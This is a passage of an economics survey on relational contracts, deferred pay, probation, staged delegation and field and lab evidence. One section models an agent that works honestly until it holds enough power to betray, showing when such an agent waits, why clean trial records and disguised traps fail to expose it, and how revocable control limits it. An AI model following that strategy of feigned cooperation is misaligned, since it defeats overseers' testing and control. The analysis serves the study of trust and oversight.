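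Ray assumes that the principal cannot withhold pay in the current period. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints*, drop this assumption. Two risk-neutral parties both invest, and either can seize part of their joint output. The efficient contract postpones the consumption of at most one of them. That party consumes nothing at first and may invest more than the efficient amount, because the extra output gives the other party more now in return for better terms later. In finite time, the contract reaches a steady phase in which both invest efficiently or, if that is not sustainable, both invest too little. Thomas and Worrall (2018), in *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information*, find that this result can fail when the parties are risk-averse. If the first-best cannot be achieved and conditions vary, the parties may permanently give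 up some output to share risk better.

### Probation and tenure

In *Relational Contracts, Limited Liability, and Employment Dynamics* (Fong and Li, 2009), effort is again hidden. Both sides see whether the worker succeeds, but no court can enforce pay that depends on success, and the wage cannot fall below a minimum. When the relationship produces a large surplus and the minimum is high enough, the best contract begins with probation at that minimum wage. The firm eventually either dismisses the worker or grants permanent employment with a bonus for each success. The task worth 100 follows this path.

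The firm rewards early successes with job security because security raises the chance that a profitable relationship survives, whereas a bonus only divides the profit. It delays dismissals for the same reason. When successes are rare, the contract can set a fixed date by which the worker must either earn tenure or leave, like the up-or-out rules of professional firms.

When the surplus is small, a bonus large enough to motivate effort by itself would not be credible. The firm then combines a smaller bonus with a continuing threat of dismissal and never grants tenure, as on the task worth 50. A firm that could commit would offer more job security. Fong and Li (2017) report in the published version that the relationship is less likely to survive than under the best binding contract, and is less efficient if it does survive.

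Like all deferred pay, a probation can tempt an employer to break its promise, in this case by dismissing workers before the higher wage is due. Under Henry Ford's five-dollar-day programme, workers spent six months at the market wage of about 2.50 dollars a day before they qualified for 5, and some feared that Ford would dismiss them just before the six months were up. Fong and Li cite Raff and Summers's suggestion that this fear kept Ford from making the probation longer.

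### Starting again with someone else

The limit of 200 depends on the assumption that default ends all effort. If the principal can instead replace the agent at no cost with one who doesn't know about the default, she will honour a stake only if doing so leaves her at least as well off as hiring the newcomer would. But a success has to leave the agent with more than it started with, and she would save exactly that extra amount by hiring someone else. The agent foresees that she won't pay it, so nobody works. A court that enforced each period's bonus would restore effort on the task worth 100, but not on the task worth 50.

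Ray reaches a similar conclusion for his model, where only agreements whose terms never change remain possible if replacing the agent costs nothing. Terms that improve over time become possible again if later agents can see how the principal treated earlier ones, or if replacement is expensive. In the running example, where success is worth 100 and a new agent would get the same bonus, defaulting saves the principal 25 now but means she must replace the agent next period. She keeps her promise if replacing the agent would cost her at least about 26.

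Easy replacement therefore makes the principal's threats more credible and her promises less so.

The agent may also be able to start again elsewhere. Ray points out that low starting terms then protect the whole market, because an agent that cheats has to accept those terms again. He expects that if information about past conduct became scarcer, the markets most likely to survive would be those where principals have most of the bargaining power.

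### Renegotiation

Both sides may also want to change a contract after bad luck. *Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory* (Ohlendorf and Schmitz, 2012) considers two periods of hidden effort by an agent with limited wealth. The best binding contract asks for more effort in the second period after a success than after a failure. If the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, the principal may prefer a project with lower returns, so a project can be "too good" to finance.

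The two-period version of the running example, without discounting, shows how this can happen. If success is worth 56, the principal will not pay for effort after a first-period failure, because effort would add 22.4 and cost her 22.5. Her threat to withhold the second bonus is therefore credible, and she expects about 67 over the two periods. If success is worth 57, effort in the second period adds 22.8. After a failure she would gain 0.3 by offering the agent a new bonus of 25, which would give the agent another 12.5 of expected rent. To keep the agent working in the first period, she must then raise the agent's reward for first-period success by the same amount, and her expected total falls to 57.6. She is therefore better off when success is worth 56 than when it is worth anything between 56.25 and about 62.

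No change to the agreements in Ray's model would benefit both sides. The agreements could still break down if the principal used her original bargaining power again each period, because she would keep returning the agent to its starting terms. Ray notes that only unchanging terms could survive such bargaining.

Planned renegotiation can also help. In *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, Kostadinov studies parties who observe each other's actions and sign long-term contracts designed to punish misconduct. If both behave, they replace the remaining terms with better ones. This arrangement can achieve first-best outcomes when the principal is not protected by limited liability.

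### Savings that the principal cannot see

Wealth helped the risk-neutral agent in the running example because the agent could use it to post a bond. But wealth can hurt a risk-averse agent whose effort the principal can see. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, study such an agent when it can save and neither side can commit. Compared with a poorer agent, a richer one values further pay less and would live better without the job.

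If the agent can save in secret, the most tempting plan is to live modestly, work until a chosen date and then stop for good. To prevent this, the principal has to pay more and more for the same effort as the agent's earnings accumulate. That lowers her future profits, and she cannot credibly promise a payment larger than what the rest of the relationship is worth to her. Lower profits therefore reduce the pay she can promise, which reduces effort and lowers profits further. Unless both sides are patient enough to sustain the first-best from the start, effort and pay eventually decline.

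If savings are public, the agreement can specify the agent's consumption as well as its effort. The agent spends heavily at first and runs down its savings, which makes it more willing to work. Effort and pay rise over time and approach an efficient level. The prospect of higher profits later also makes the principal's early promises more credible. These gains depend on the agent becoming poorer, which is uncomfortable even if the agent accepts the agreement.

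### Handing over knowledge in instalments

Some transfers cannot be undone, so the party that makes them needs payment it can rely on. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies a principal who wants an expert to train a novice, even though the novice will later compete with the expert for work. The principal can verify the training only one period later, no court can enforce their agreement, and the novice cannot unlearn what he learned.

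Suppose that fully training a novice would raise the principal's income by 20 a period and lower the expert's by 9.5, and that partial training would have proportional effects. At a discount factor of 0.95, the expert would need 190 to make up for the income he loses by training the novice fully. If he completed the training before being paid, the principal would have no reason to pay him, but if she paid first, he would have no reason to train the novice. The best self-enforcing contract therefore has him transfer the knowledge in parts.

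| Period | Share of knowledge taught | Payment at the start of the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 95 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 23.75 |

Each payment covers the expert's future losses from the lesson the principal has just verified. It also equals the value of the next lesson to the principal, so she pays to keep the lessons going. She never pays in advance, and the first lesson is as large as the arrangement can support. In this example, the contract is worth 190 to the principal, compared with 199.5 if she could commit.

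Patience speeds up the transfer but never makes it immediate. Kuang and colleagues find that the transfer may never be completed if the parties are moderately patient. In an extension where experts retire, each expert finishes training his successor before he leaves. If he did not, the principal would have to pay to bring the successor up to standard. She never incurs that cost, but she benefits when it is higher, because she then has more to lose by defaulting and the expert has more reason to trust her.

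### What it costs to secure a promise

The principal can put the agent's stake in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it under agreed rules. This removes her temptation to keep the money, but it ties up capital. Suppose she holds back 237.5, which at a discount factor of 0.95 has to grow to 250 by the next period, a return of about 5.3 percent. If the account earns 3 percent, she has to add about 5.4 every period, more than half of the 10 that effort contributes on the task worth 50. If default would end all future effort, she needs to put in escrow only the part of the stake that she would otherwise refuse to pay, but if she could easily hire someone else, she needs to put in nearly all of it.

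Escrow also needs a rule for who gets the money. If a court can verify the results, the rule can depend on them. If it cannot, the principal could promise that the money will go to a charity whenever she reports a failure, so that she gains nothing by lying. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, explains that models of contracting usually exclude such promises because both parties would prefer to cancel the gift once the result is known. If they split a deposit of 25 equally after a reported failure, the principal gains 12.5 by lying about a success, and the agent gets only half the reward needed for a real success.

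Court enforcement can also weaken the informal part of an agreement. In Watson's example, a worker chooses among three projects, and a court sees only a noisy signal of his choice. A bonus tied to that signal can get him to choose a project that yields 6 in total, but not the best one, which yields 8. The manager sees the choice and can add an informal reward for choosing the best project. That reward would have to be 11 without the court, but only 3 with the best court-enforced bonus. However, the court also reduces what the parties lose if the informal agreement breaks down, because they could still obtain 6. The informal promise is therefore credible only if the discount factor is at least about 0.58 without the court and 0.60 with it.

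A trustee can judge results that a court cannot, but he may be wrong or dishonest. If he misjudged one result in ten in the running example, the bonus would have to rise from 25 to about 31, and the agent's rent would rise from 12.5 to about 15.6. A trustee who holds a large stake is also worth bribing.

Reputation requires no deposit. If later agents learn of every default and refuse to work, the limit of 200 applies again. Ray concedes that perfect observation is too strong an assumption. When outsiders see only part of the record, they need statistical tests to tell a principal who cheats from one whose agents shirked, and they can punish an honest principal by mistake. Ray conjectures that the agent's terms would still improve in this case but might not reach the best ones for the agent. A principal with many agents can use the profit from all of them to back a large debt to one, but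 she cannot owe them more in total than their combined future effort is worth to her.

She can also give the agent control that she cannot take back, as in the transferable control models. An agent that owns the task collects 50 for each success and works without any promise from her. But the task is worth 700 to the agent, and a stake of only 250 is needed to secure effort, so the gift costs her 450 more than necessary. She could recover the 450 by asking the agent for 25 out of each success, but if no court can verify the successes, she would depend on the agent's promise to pay.

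## Can a trial period expose an agent that is only waiting for power?

At a discount factor of 0.95, a stake of 250 keeps the agent in the running example working whether it likes the principal or wishes her harm. Its good conduct therefore doesn't show what it would do if it had no stake to lose. The contracts described so far were mostly designed for hidden effort, but an agent that works honestly only until it has enough power that it no longer needs the principal has a hidden type.

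Economists usually study the two problems separately. In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes models in which future rewards and punishments motivate people from models in which people act to signal their type. The framework Watson surveyed in 2021 assumes that nobody has private information at the start, and he treats his earlier work on partners with hidden motives as less closely related to it.

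### An enemy that serves honestly

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they gain credibility by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service. An enemy can build trust in the same way and exploit it later.

In one of Sobel's models, an adviser knows something the principal doesn't, and the stakes vary randomly each time. In a simplified version, the adviser gives two pieces of advice. The principal gains 10 if the first is true and loses 10 if it is false. For the second, she gains or loses 100. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose payoff is the opposite of hers. She stops listening after one lie.

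An enemy that lies at once gains 10. If it tells the truth first and lies second, it loses 10 and then gains 100, so it does better to wait. It would wait whenever the second stake was more than twice the first. If one adviser in ten is an enemy, the principal should follow both pieces of advice, even though she knows that an enemy will lie the second time. She expects to gain 10 from the first and 80 from the second. She learns nothing about the adviser from the first piece of advice, because it is true whether or not the adviser is an enemy.

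Enemies reveal themselves early only if the principal is suspicious to begin with. Suppose six advisers in ten are enemies. If every enemy told the truth the first time, the principal would ignore the second piece of advice, and the enemies would have gained nothing by helping her. If every enemy lied the first time, a true report would prove that the adviser was a friend, so any enemy would gain by telling the truth. In equilibrium, a third of the enemies lie the first time. An adviser that tells the truth then has a 50 percent chance of being an enemy, down from 60, which is just low enough for the principal to be willing to follow its second piece of advice. She follows it one time in five, which makes waiting as good for an enemy as lying at once.

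Waiting can also increase the potential gain. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who may have secret intelligence about a target. The spy leaves it unused for a while to seem ignorant. The target then acts more openly, which makes the intelligence more tempting to use. Eventually the spy uses it and no longer seems ignorant.

### The condition for betrayal

Let *G*ₜ be what the agent would gain by betraying the principal in period *t*, *u*ₜ what it gets in that period by cooperating, and *V*ₜ₊₁ the value of still having her trust in the next period. With a discount factor *d*, the agent cooperates as long as

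*G*ₜ ≤ *u*ₜ + *dV*ₜ₊₁.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) uses a condition of this form. The value of continued trust includes both future pay and any later opportunity to betray.

The agent with permanent security earns a rent of 12.5 per period, which is worth 250. It stays honest if betrayal would bring it 200 and betrays if betrayal would bring it 300. If it could gain 200 by betraying today or 300 by betraying next period, it cooperates today, because waiting is worth 12.5 + 0.95 × 300 = 297.5. While it waits, the principal sees the same honest work from it as from an agent that values its job.

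Now suppose the principal hands over control in three irreversible steps, after which betrayal would bring the agent 100, 200 and 400. A hostile agent that gets nothing from honest work passes up the 100 because the 200 it could take next period is worth 190 today. It then passes up the 200 because the 400 it could take a period later is worth 380. After the third step it has nothing better to wait for, so it betrays. Staging therefore restrains such an agent only until the last irreversible transfer. Adding a fourth step that raised the gain from betrayal to 800 would only postpone the betrayal and make it larger.

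An agent may betray a principal without being hostile. Harry Pei studies a repeated game in which every type of seller gains by betraying buyers who trust it. An ordinary agent that could take 50 has good reason to stay honest while taking it would put 250 at risk. But if its pay and position become irrevocable, it can take the 50 and lose nothing.

### Raising the stakes slowly

In another of Sobel's models, a lender chooses the size of each loan, and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests it or defaults. The loans grow gradually. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) examine partners who are each unsure of the other's motives. The partners jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time, and each can cooperate or betray. The stakes start small, and good types can cooperate however pessimistic both partners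 are at first.

Hua and Watson study a principal and an agent instead. Each period, the principal chooses a level of responsibility between 0 and 1. Each side's gain from cooperation, the agent's gain from betrayal and the principal's loss from betrayal are all proportional to that level. A betrayal ends the relationship. Suppose that at full responsibility, cooperation is worth 12.5 per period to each side and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent that could gain less than 250 by betrayal is then a good type, because it can cooperate forever, while any agent that could gain more is a bad type and will eventually betray.

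Whether a bad agent betrays now depends on how fast its responsibility will grow. If it could gain *G* at full responsibility, then waiting one period is no better than betraying now if the level grows by a factor of at most

(*G* − 12.5)/(0.95*G*).

| Gain from betrayal at full responsibility | Fastest growth per period at which the agent will betray now | Periods to rise from a tenth of full responsibility to all of it |
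|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0.2% | about 1,140 |
| 300 | 0.9% | about 264 |
| 500 | 2.6% | about 89 |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | about 60 |

The agents with the most to gain from betrayal betray first, because the honest pay they collect while waiting is small compensation for postponing a large prize. Bad agents with only slightly more to gain than a good one are the hardest to detect. Hua and Watson assume a gap between good and bad types, so the last bad agent reveals itself in a finite time.

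If the principal could commit to a schedule, she might want every bad agent to betray in the first period, when little is at stake. Hua and Watson find that she prefers this when her loss from a betrayal is larger than any agent's gain. Without that commitment, she would give the agent full responsibility after one period without a betrayal, because she would be certain that it was good. A bad agent that could take 500 with full responsibility would foresee this, so it would pass up the 50 available at a tenth of full responsibility and take the 500 one period later.

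The principal might instead let bad agents work honestly until they reach the top. An agent with 500 to gain from betrayal that starts at a tenth of full responsibility does 89 periods of honest work on the way up. Discounted to the start, that work is worth about 45 to the principal. If the agent then betrays her and she loses 1,000, the discounted loss is only about 10. As the last period approaches, however, the loss is discounted less, and she would rather keep the agent at its present level of responsibility.

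Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the principal would never want to speed up or delay. Under these schedules, responsibility rises gradually, and bad agents keep dropping out until only good ones remain. At each stage before the end, enough bad agents are left to keep the principal cautious. Watson found a similar contrast in the earlier partnership model, where the types separate quickly in the best equilibria but not in the one that survives renegotiation.

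Small stakes also allow some trust that would otherwise be impossible. Suppose the principal loses 1,000 if an agent with full responsibility betrays it and gains 250 if the agent cooperates honestly. A principal who must choose between giving full responsibility and none will then hire only if at least 80 percent of agents are good. Hua and Watson prove that intermediate levels of responsibility make some cooperation possible whatever the proportion of good agents.

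In this theory, a trial can expose every bad agent, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that a small betrayal brings a proportionate gain. If an agent wants something that only full control can give it, betraying at a tenth of full responsibility is worth 0 to it instead of 50, so no schedule, however slow, will make it reveal itself early.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose one agent in ten is bad and good agents never misbehave. If bad agents never misbehave in trials either, a clean trial is equally likely with both, so the chance that the agent is bad remains 10 percent after any number of trials. Now suppose a bad agent slips in a fraction *s* of trials, by mistake or because it cannot resist a small gain. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the agent is bad is

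0.1(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 0.9].

| How often a bad agent slips | After 100 clean trials | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% of trials | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| 1% of trials | 3.9% | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |

If the principal would lose 100 times as much from a betrayal as she gains from an honest agent, she should trust an agent only when the chance that it is bad is below about 1 percent. Reaching that level takes about 240 clean trials if bad agents slip in 1 percent of trials, and about 2,400 if they slip in 0.1 percent.

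She rarely knows the slip rate, and clean trials cannot settle it, because a good agent and a careful bad one would both produce them. Suppose half of the bad agents slip 1 percent of the time and the other half never do. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the agent is bad is about 5.5 percent, and further trials can never bring it below about 5.3 percent, because bad agents that never slip pass every trial.

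Mistakes by good agents also weaken the evidence. Suppose the chance that an agent is bad starts at 10 percent, and good agents slip in 0.5 percent of trials and bad ones in 1 percent. Then 300 clean trials lower that chance only to 2.4 percent. A single slip is weak evidence of bad aims, since it raises the chance from 10 percent to only about 18.

### What makes a trial informative

The trial should give a bad agent a reason to do something that a good agent would not. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) examines a borrower who may be dishonest and who pledges an asset to secure each loan. If the borrower owes 100 and the asset is worth 120, even a dishonest borrower has reason to repay. If the asset's price falls to 60, defaulting would save 40, so repayment is better evidence of honesty.

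A bad agent that recognises a trial can behave well during it and betray the principal later, so the stakes have to look real. Suppose an opportunity to take 500 comes up every period, but some are traps, and the agent can't tell which. Keeping its job is worth 250. If 40 percent are traps, taking an opportunity is worth 300 on average, so a bad agent takes the first one. The principal catches it at no loss 40 percent of the time and suffers a real betrayal the other 60 percent. If 60 percent are traps, taking an opportunity is worth only 200 on average, so a bad agent stays honest and its record looks like a good agent's. Frequent traps therefore prevent betrayal without identifying bad agents, and they work only as long as the principal keeps setting them.

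The agent must also lose something by waiting. Suppose the job has a 5 percent chance of ending after each period for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. Responsibility can then grow by 8 percent per period, instead of 2.6 percent, and an agent with 500 to gain will still betray early. At that rate, the rise from a tenth of full responsibility to all of it takes about 30 periods instead of 89. But the risk of losing the job also reduces the value of honest cooperation to the agent to 128. Agents that could gain between 128 and 250 by betraying would have stayed honest in a secure job, but now have reason to betray.

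Finally, the principal should be able to take control back. Suppose a disloyal agent with full responsibility could take 40 per period. If the principal could never remove it, this would be worth 800 to the agent, more than the 250 it would earn honestly. If she notices and removes it within seven periods, it gets at most about 241 and does better to stay honest. If she takes eight periods or longer, it does better to betray her. But as with transferable control, a principal who always steps in before then learns little about the agent's aims.

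## What do experiments and real contracts show?

Researchers have tested parts of this theory separately, on farms, in laboratories and in a company that two economists set up for the purpose. There is good evidence that people work harder when they keep more of what they produce. The evidence on deferred pay is thinner. Much of the evidence on staged control comes from investors' contracts, which show what the parties agreed to but not how well the arrangements worked.

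### A larger share of the harvest

The incentive constraint implies that an agent works harder when it gains more from success. In *Moral Hazard*, Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) tested this in Uganda with BRAC, a non-governmental organisation that rented plots of about half an acre to young women who wanted to farm, and gave them seeds and training. All 304 tenants, in 237 villages, signed a contract that let them keep half of one season's crop.

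The researchers varied the terms only after the tenants had signed, assigning them at random by village. Some tenants still kept half the crop, while others learned that they would keep 75 percent. A third group kept half and would also receive cash at harvest, either a fixed sum or a lottery with the same average. The researchers included the cash because a larger share makes a tenant richer and exposes her to more risk, and either effect might change how she farms. Tenants had a reason to understate their crop, so agriculture students estimated it on each plot shortly before the harvest.

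| Terms | Average output per plot (US dollars, adjusted for local prices) | Difference from the ordinary half share | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half share | 95 | | |
| 75 percent share | 151 | +56 | 19 |
| Half share plus fixed cash | 113 | +18 | 26 |
| Half share plus lottery | 88 | −7 | 16 |

The larger share raised output by about 60 percent, and the cash had no clear effect. Burchardi and colleagues conclude that the incentive, not the extra income, raised output. The fixed-cash comparison leaves some room for doubt, because the gap between 56 and 18 could be due to chance.

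Tenants with the larger share used more than twice as much fertiliser, bought more tools and grew riskier crops. The researchers roughly estimate that the extra inputs and the extra risk each account for about half of the gain. Hidden effort on these farms therefore consisted partly of choosing what to plant and what to buy. A landlord could observe these choices only at great expense, since measuring crops and soil took up a large part of the research budget.

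The stronger incentive cut BRAC's expected income as landlord by a fifth, from about 48 dollars (half of 95) to about 38 (a quarter of 151), while the tenant's more than doubled. BRAC was in the same position as the principal with the task worth 50, who does better without the effort. An entry fee of more than 10 dollars would have more than covered BRAC's loss. The researchers estimate that the better terms were worth 45 to 55 dollars a season to a moderately risk-averse tenant, so both sides could have gained. Tenants in the control group had average savings of about 122 dollars, which suggests that many could have paid. But BRAC had ruled out fixed rents after group discussions in which lack of credit and fear of a bad harvest came up as obstacles. The experiment doesn't show which obstacle mattered more, because the cash arrived at harvest, too late to serve as a bond.

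The study lost many tenants. The researchers measured 228 tenants' plots in the first season and 192 in the second, but the main result holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing tenants. The larger share raised output by 69 percent in the first season and only 27 percent in the second, when the rains are usually lighter and BRAC told tenants about their new terms three months late. The tenants also had more schooling than most Ugandan tenant farmers, and those with more schooling responded more strongly, so the effect might be about 40 percent smaller for a tenant farmer with average schooling.

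Each contract lasted one season, with no promise of renewal, so the experiment did not vary the threat of losing the land. *Empowerment and Efficiency* (2002), by Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak, studies a reform in the Indian state of West Bengal that changed that threat. From the late 1970s, the state entitled registered tenants to a larger share of the crop and made it harder for landlords to evict them, and farm output rose. Burchardi and colleagues point out that because both changes came together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

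The distinction matters because, as Banerjee and his co-authors recognised, security could raise or lower output. It removes the threat of eviction, which may have made tenants work, but it also encourages them to invest in the land and helps them bargain for a better share. The rise in output shows that the reform as a whole did more good than harm, but not that tenants work harder once they cannot lose their land.

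### Deferred pay in the laboratory

Lazear's theory predicts that workers will put in effort now to protect high wages later. *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts* (Huck, Seltzer and Wallace, 2011) reports the first experimental test of this prediction. Participants playing firms offered wages over several periods, and those playing workers chose their effort. In one version, firms could commit to the later wages. In others, they could not, or a computer set the wages. The comparison was meant to separate the effect of financial incentives from the effects of goodwill toward the employer and the employer's reputation.

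*Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange* (Huck, Seltzer and Wallace, 2004), an earlier version of the study, found that workers responded strongly to the wages offered for later periods. In about 70 percent of cases, they chose the effort that paid them best, given the offer. Firms that at first hesitated to defer pay learned over time that it was worth doing.

Workers also put in more effort for a person who offered unusually high wages, but not for a computer that made the same offer. So part of their effort repaid generosity, a motive the theory leaves out. Such goodwill can narrow the advantage of deferring pay. *Deferred compensation vs. efficiency wages* (Macpherson, Prasad and Salmon, 2014) compared deferred pay with an efficiency wage, which is set high enough to make the job worth keeping. As the theory predicts, deferred pay elicited effort at a lower cost, but the difference was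 small because workers on the efficiency wage did more than their own interest required.

These experiments test whether people understand and respond to deferred pay when the rules are clear. The sums are small, and being dismissed in the game has no consequences outside it, so the experiments are weak evidence about how someone would behave when their pension depends on thirty years of results.

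Robert Hutchens studied real jobs in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts* (1987). If employers defer pay because they cannot easily watch their workers, they should do so less in jobs with repetitive tasks, where monitoring is easy. Hutchens found that such jobs were less likely to come with pensions and mandatory retirement. This supports the theory's account of where employers use deferred pay, but it is little evidence about whether deferred pay makes anyone work harder. Repetitive jobs also differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to monitoring that affect pensions.

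### Wages that arrive late

Musa and Sonnenstuhl (2025), in *Working Without Wages*, directly tested how unreliable pay affects effort. They registered a company in Lagos, Nigeria, and hired 600 people to label images for several months. They sent some applicants a letter guaranteeing payment on time and others a letter warning of a 10 to 50 percent chance of not being paid in a given pay cycle. A control group received no information about reliability. The researchers then delayed pay for a randomly chosen group of the employees they had warned.

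Employees who were owed wages worked slightly better. Their accuracy score rose by 0.5 percent, and they completed 5.6 percent more tasks without a mistake. They were not absent more often and did not work shorter hours. The improvement came mainly from people with poor alternatives, who had most to lose if the job ended before they were paid. This fits the idea that unpaid wages act as a stake, but the effect is small, and the evidence covers only the early part of the job and people who had been warned.

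The company delayed wages at random, regardless of the quality of the work, so employees could protect the money only by keeping their jobs and hoping to be paid. In the contract that the theory recommends, the employee's stake depends on results.

The experiment provides more evidence about the principal's promises. Among people who had not been looking for a job, the guarantee raised the share who accepted by 11 percentage points, or about a quarter. Among active jobseekers, more than 95 percent accepted whichever letter they received. The extra recruits were no more productive than the others. Musa and Sonnenstuhl estimate that an employer who withholds wages loses only about 0.2 percent of productivity, even though workers value reliable pay at more than a typical week's wage.

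In the study's survey of 1,279 Lagos workers, 30 percent had been paid late or not at all. Of those, 19 percent left the job and 1 percent took legal action. In Ray's theory, promises become weak when agents are easy to replace, and Lagos employers can fill vacancies quickly. Breaking a promise would probably hurt them more in a tighter labour market. The study also leaves out how other firms are affected when people who distrust employers start their own businesses.

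### How long to hold a banker's bonus

Banks also defer pay to wait for better evidence, which is the reason Inderst and Opp studied. In October 2025, UK regulators decided that banks were deferring pay for too long.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), a joint statement with the Financial Conduct Authority, sets a single minimum bonus deferral period of four years for senior bankers and others who take large risks on a bank's behalf. The regulators first proposed five years for senior managers, then shortened this to four after consulting the industry. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the change as a cut from eight years to four. The eight-year figure includes a waiting period of up to a year before bankers could sell deferred shares.

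Two other changes matter as much as the shorter period. Banks may now start paying out the deferred part after one year instead of three. The minimum share of a large bonus that they must defer has also fallen, from 60 percent of the whole amount to 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest. The table shows the effect on a £1 million bonus for a higher-paid senior manager, if the bank follows the minimum rules and pays the deferred part in equal yearly instalments.

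| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred part of the bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Instalments paid | Years 3 to 7 | Years 1 to 4 |
| Still unpaid after the third year's instalment | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Total unpaid, if the manager earns the same bonus every year | £3 million | £1.17 million |

The manager's stake therefore falls by about 60 percent, a larger drop than the change from seven years to four suggests.

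The regulators' main evidence is an internal analysis of how long it takes to discover the bad results of risk-taking. About 70 percent were discovered within four years, but less than half within three. This supports deferring pay for four years rather than the three that some in the industry wanted. But more than a fifth of the problems surface in the fourth year, when only a quarter of the deferred pay is still unpaid, and about 30 percent surface later. The analysis includes only problems that someone has found, and a few late ones may cost a bank more than many early ones.

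The regulators answer that banks should stop payments while they investigate a banker, and may cut a bonus from one year for misconduct in another. Banks can also reclaim pay under existing clawback rules or choose a longer deferral. The regulators also wanted the reform to bring the UK into line with most other countries and help its banks compete for staff. They expect banks to move some pay from fixed salaries into bonuses, which a banker can lose. If that happens, a shorter deferral could apply to more money.

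Banks may also apply the shorter period to unpaid bonuses awarded under the old rules. A banker's existing stake can therefore shrink without any new evidence about his decisions. In the dynamic theory, the parties would have expected such a change and behaved differently from the start. The regulators' figures don't measure whether bankers took fewer risks under the longer deferral, which was not randomly assigned.

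### Control that depends on results

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, write contracts that resemble staged delegation. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts allocate rights to profits, board seats, votes and liquidation proceeds separately, and often make them depend on the company's results. If a company does badly, the investors take full control. As it does better, the founder keeps or regains more control. If it does very well, the investors keep their share of the profits but give up most of their other rights.

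Founders also earn many of their own shares over time and lose the unearned ones if they leave. The contracts therefore combine deferred pay with control that grows with success, and they allow investors to take control back. They are good evidence that experienced investors find such terms worth negotiating. But the terms weren't assigned at random, so we can't tell from these contracts whether the terms made founders work harder. A company may do well and earn more freedom simply because its founder was able from the start.

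Investors also keep control by funding companies in stages. *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) models founders who learn that a project has failed but hide it because they enjoy running the company. An investor who pays for one stage at a time loses less to such a founder. But the next stage often depends on finding new investors, who may not appear even if the project is sound.

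Parry fitted this model to the funding histories of US start-ups that first raised money between 2005 and 2015. He estimates that about 40 percent closed while still worth continuing. With continued funding, half of these would have been sold or listed on a stock exchange, raising the share of all start-ups that succeed this way from 30 to 50 percent. Investors who foresee the problem provide more money at the start, which gives founders longer to hide a failure. He also estimates that, at any moment, 12 percent of start-ups with money left should already have closed.

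The agent in the running example loses its job only after bad results, but the start-ups Parry studies can do everything right and still close. His estimates show how expensive staging can be when the first principal cannot promise the next stage. The estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody observes what a closed company would have achieved. They also concern hidden failure, which is closely related to hidden effort but not the same.

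### Principals who will not let go

Staged delegation also fails if the principal holds on to authority when she would earn more by giving it up. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening looked for this behavior in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), a laboratory experiment based on Aghion and Tirole's theory. The principal first chose whether she or the agent would have the final say, and then each decided how hard to search for a good project.

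Many principals kept authority even though delegating would have paid them more. Those in charge searched harder than was worthwhile, and many subordinates searched less than their own interest required. Agents without authority lost even more initiative than the theory predicts, which strengthens the case for delegation. However, the reluctance to delegate in the experiment suggests that principals will often keep authority anyway.

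A principal might keep control because she dislikes risk or distrusts the agent. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to rule out such explanations. The researchers found the point at which each participant was indifferent between deciding herself and delegating. Each option amounted to a lottery over money, and the researchers later asked how much each lottery was worth to her when no decision was attached. Most participants valued the lottery that came with control less than the other, which means they had been giving up money to make the decision themselves.

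Even a modest preference for control can stop a principal from delegating. In the earlier search example, delegation raised her chance of getting her favourite project from 60 to 70 percent, but she would still refuse to delegate if having the final say added more than a sixth to the value of keeping authority. Agents with the same preference would accept discretion in place of more cash, which would make control a cheaper reward. Both experiments used small sums and laboratory tasks, so they don't show whether a principal becomes more willing to delegate after years with a reliable agent.

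### The missing test

None of these experiments gave an agent both a stake that rises and falls with its results and control that grows with its record. Venture capital contracts contain both, but they are not randomly assigned, so it is impossible to tell what each contributes. The two could also work against each other, because an agent with permanent control may no longer fear dismissal, and one with a large stake may not need control as a reward.

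The distance from the first-best is also unknown. Measuring it would require a comparison group that does the same work with the same luck, but whose effort the principal can observe and pay for. The Ugandan study comes closest. Tenants on a half share produced only 63 percent as much as tenants on a 75 percent share. But a tenant who keeps 75 percent still has no reason to spend a dollar that would add less than $1.33 to the crop's value. No group kept the whole crop, so the study cannot show how much output was still lost at a 75 percent share, or how much of that output would have been worth producing.

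An experiment could test the theory's prediction that, over ten periods of the running example, replacing separate bonuses with a single stake closes about four fifths of the principal's gap to the first-best, even if she cannot replace an agent that loses its job. Unlike the Lagos employees, participants would lose earned pay when honest work turned out badly. Some might give up or leave after an unlucky failure, and the principal might give in and restore their pay.

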